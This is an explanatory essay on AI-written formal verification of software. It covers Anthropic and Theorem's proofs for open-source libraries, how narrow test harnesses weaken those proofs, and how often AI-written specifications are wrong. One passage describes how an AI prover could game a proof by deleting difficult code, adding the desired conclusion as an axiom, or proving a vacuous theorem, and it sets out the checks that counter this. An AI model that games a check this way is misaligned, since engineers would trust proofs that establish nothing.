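The largest project so far went after ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, and the two found a way to avoid writing specifications by hand. Many libraries already have small test programs for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds them random data and waits for a crash. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turns each test program into a theorem:

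1. A compiler combines the library and the test program into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that turn memory errors and undefined operations into crashes.
2. A tool joins this program to a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

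The theorem is roughly this:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the test program finishes normally.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could replace the proof. "Normally" rules out memory errors and failed checks within the program. Some test programs compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, and the theorem covers that comparison too.

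Claude did this for 239 test programs. According to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to generate.

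Comparing the new proofs with seL4's 20 person-years of work makes them look more impressive than they are. Most of them show only that a particular test program does not crash, whereas seL4's proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification describes.

### A library that fails on the second read

Lim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a made-up library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. A read should return at most the data that remains, but the library mistakenly limits each read to the block's total size. The test program opens the block, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. On a first read, the remaining size and the total size are the same, so the test program never crashes and the proof succeeds.

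Suppose an ordinary program tries to read 64 bytes in two reads of 40 bytes each. Only 24 bytes remain for the second read, but the library still copies 40, taking the last 16 from whatever lies next in memory. The theorem is still true because it concerns a program that reads only once.

Real test programs also use little of the libraries they test. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs and found that the test programs called, on average, 22.1% of each library's functions. The figure was 58% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the tests may use a function in only one way, and functions they never call may share code with ones they do.

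As a remedy, Lim and colleagues had AI agents write test programs that turn their input into any permitted sequence of function calls. The agents first had to work out from the code and documentation which sequences are permitted, since a test program that reads data it has already closed may crash because of its own error rather than a bug in the code being tested. The test programs call 89.3% of the functions on average, and running them was enough to expose new bugs.

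Proving them is harder, and Lim and colleagues have released them as open challenges. A proof needs an invariant, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the data", that stays true after every permitted call, because it can no longer follow one fixed series of calls. They also left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because people could not properly review a test program that covered so much.

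### More code, and closer to the machine

Cheap proofs help most with the first of the five conditions, that the verified part includes the code that matters. The Remote Agent's deadlock and lean-zip's crash both arose in code that nobody had proved anything about. Budget is no longer a good reason to leave such code out, and neither are updates if agents can repair the proof each time the program changes, as Lim and colleagues hope they will.

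Proofs written by AI also help with the second condition, that the program behaves as the model does, because they make it practical to verify the machine code itself. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for the unmodified, compiled code of its main library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

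A proof about machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base, the subject of the fifth condition, but people then have to trust a mathematical model of the processor. The xv6 project found a bug in the RISC-V model it relied on, and Csmith's tests had earlier exposed an error in CompCert's description of the PowerPC. Still, thousands of programs can share one processor model, so fixing it benefits all of them.

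The gap between program and model widens again if an AI writes its own model from the source code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark SysMoBench, whose developers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its servers consistent. Claude produced essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying protocol. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend translating the code into a model by fixed rules, or at least running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

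### Assumptions about the world

AI-written proofs help much less with the fourth condition, that the environment assumptions hold in use. OpenNET lists threads, dynamically linked libraries and misbehaving hardware among the things Anthropic and Theorem's proofs leave out. The same kind of proof would therefore have missed both the Remote Agent's deadlock and a flipped bit like the one suspected on JetBlue Flight 1230. Proofs could cover threads, however, since the model in the xv6 project includes shared memory and attached devices.

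When AI can write proofs quickly, engineers can at least redo them under different assumptions. For the car that must stop before a wall, they could ask for separate proofs assuming dry-road braking, wet-road braking and a speed sensor that reads 5 m/s too low. The results would show which assumptions the car's safety depends on most, but the engineers would still have to find out how wet the road gets. Ariane 5's engineers could have used such tools to repeat an analysis of the old software in an afternoon, but the project had left the new trajectory out of the requirements.

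### Kleppmann's case, and its limit

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Cheaper proofs would let people verify much more software, and AI-written code would increase the need for proofs because people would otherwise have to review all of it. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. Language models often make things up, but for proofs "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

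The prediction has held up well. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, finds it hard to deny that formal verification has become mainstream, but is not confident in a system just because somebody has formally verified it. The argument about hallucination is also mostly right, though checkers occasionally have bugs. But it covers only invalid proofs, and people can also misunderstand what a valid proof establishes.

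One way is through a theorem that is true and useless. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One system, Kimina, translated the step as

theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51

where ℕ restricts x to the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The theorem therefore makes a claim about nothing, and Lean accepts a proof of it. The researchers found such silent changes in every system of this type that they tested, and most of all in the ones that were best at translating correct statements.

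The same thing can happen to a safety proof. The braking theorem begins with the condition 2bd > v². If somebody enters the braking rate b as 0, the condition becomes 0 > v², which is false at every speed. The theorem then holds for any controller, including one that accelerates toward the wall. A simple precaution is to ask for one realistic starting state that meets the theorem's conditions, which would expose this error because no such state exists.

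An AI might also change the program. If asked to prove that a library never crashes, it could delete the difficult parts. Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged changes for auditing. A third trick is to add the desired conclusion as an axiom. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that when agents produced the computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, Anthropic confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic circuits, applies similar checks to its own agents.

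These precautions work because people have decided exactly what the theorem states before the agent starts. Mathematicians stated Fermat's Last Theorem in one line centuries ago, for example. If an agent also writes the specification, a tool can confirm that nobody changed it later, but not that it was right to begin with.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean could process 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of the translations Lean could process had the wrong meaning. In another study, language models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs, some rejected correct ones, and some omitted assumptions about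 the inputs. Other language models, acting as judges, missed a quarter of these failures, so review by a second AI is not yet sufficient.

People therefore still do much of this work. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the definitions and the statements to be proved, which needed dozens of rounds of review. A full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. To make this easier, Succinct had Claude display the formal statements beside their English versions. Reviewing the statements was still much less work than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

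The Signal proofs show the same division on a larger scale. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours to read them. Ammann wants people to audit these parts most carefully, though auditors will probably catch wrong lines more often than missing ones.

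Testing against a working program can replace some of this judgement, although no such reference exists for a safe landing. In the October project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The project then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The two agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all known edge cases.

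Proofs written by AI could still have exposed some of the bad specifications in aviation. With an AI to write the model and run the search, engineers could easily test every assumption like Airbus's that no single air data unit could make an A330 dive. Boeing's assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would react would have been harder to test, because that required putting pilots in a simulator with all the warnings going off.
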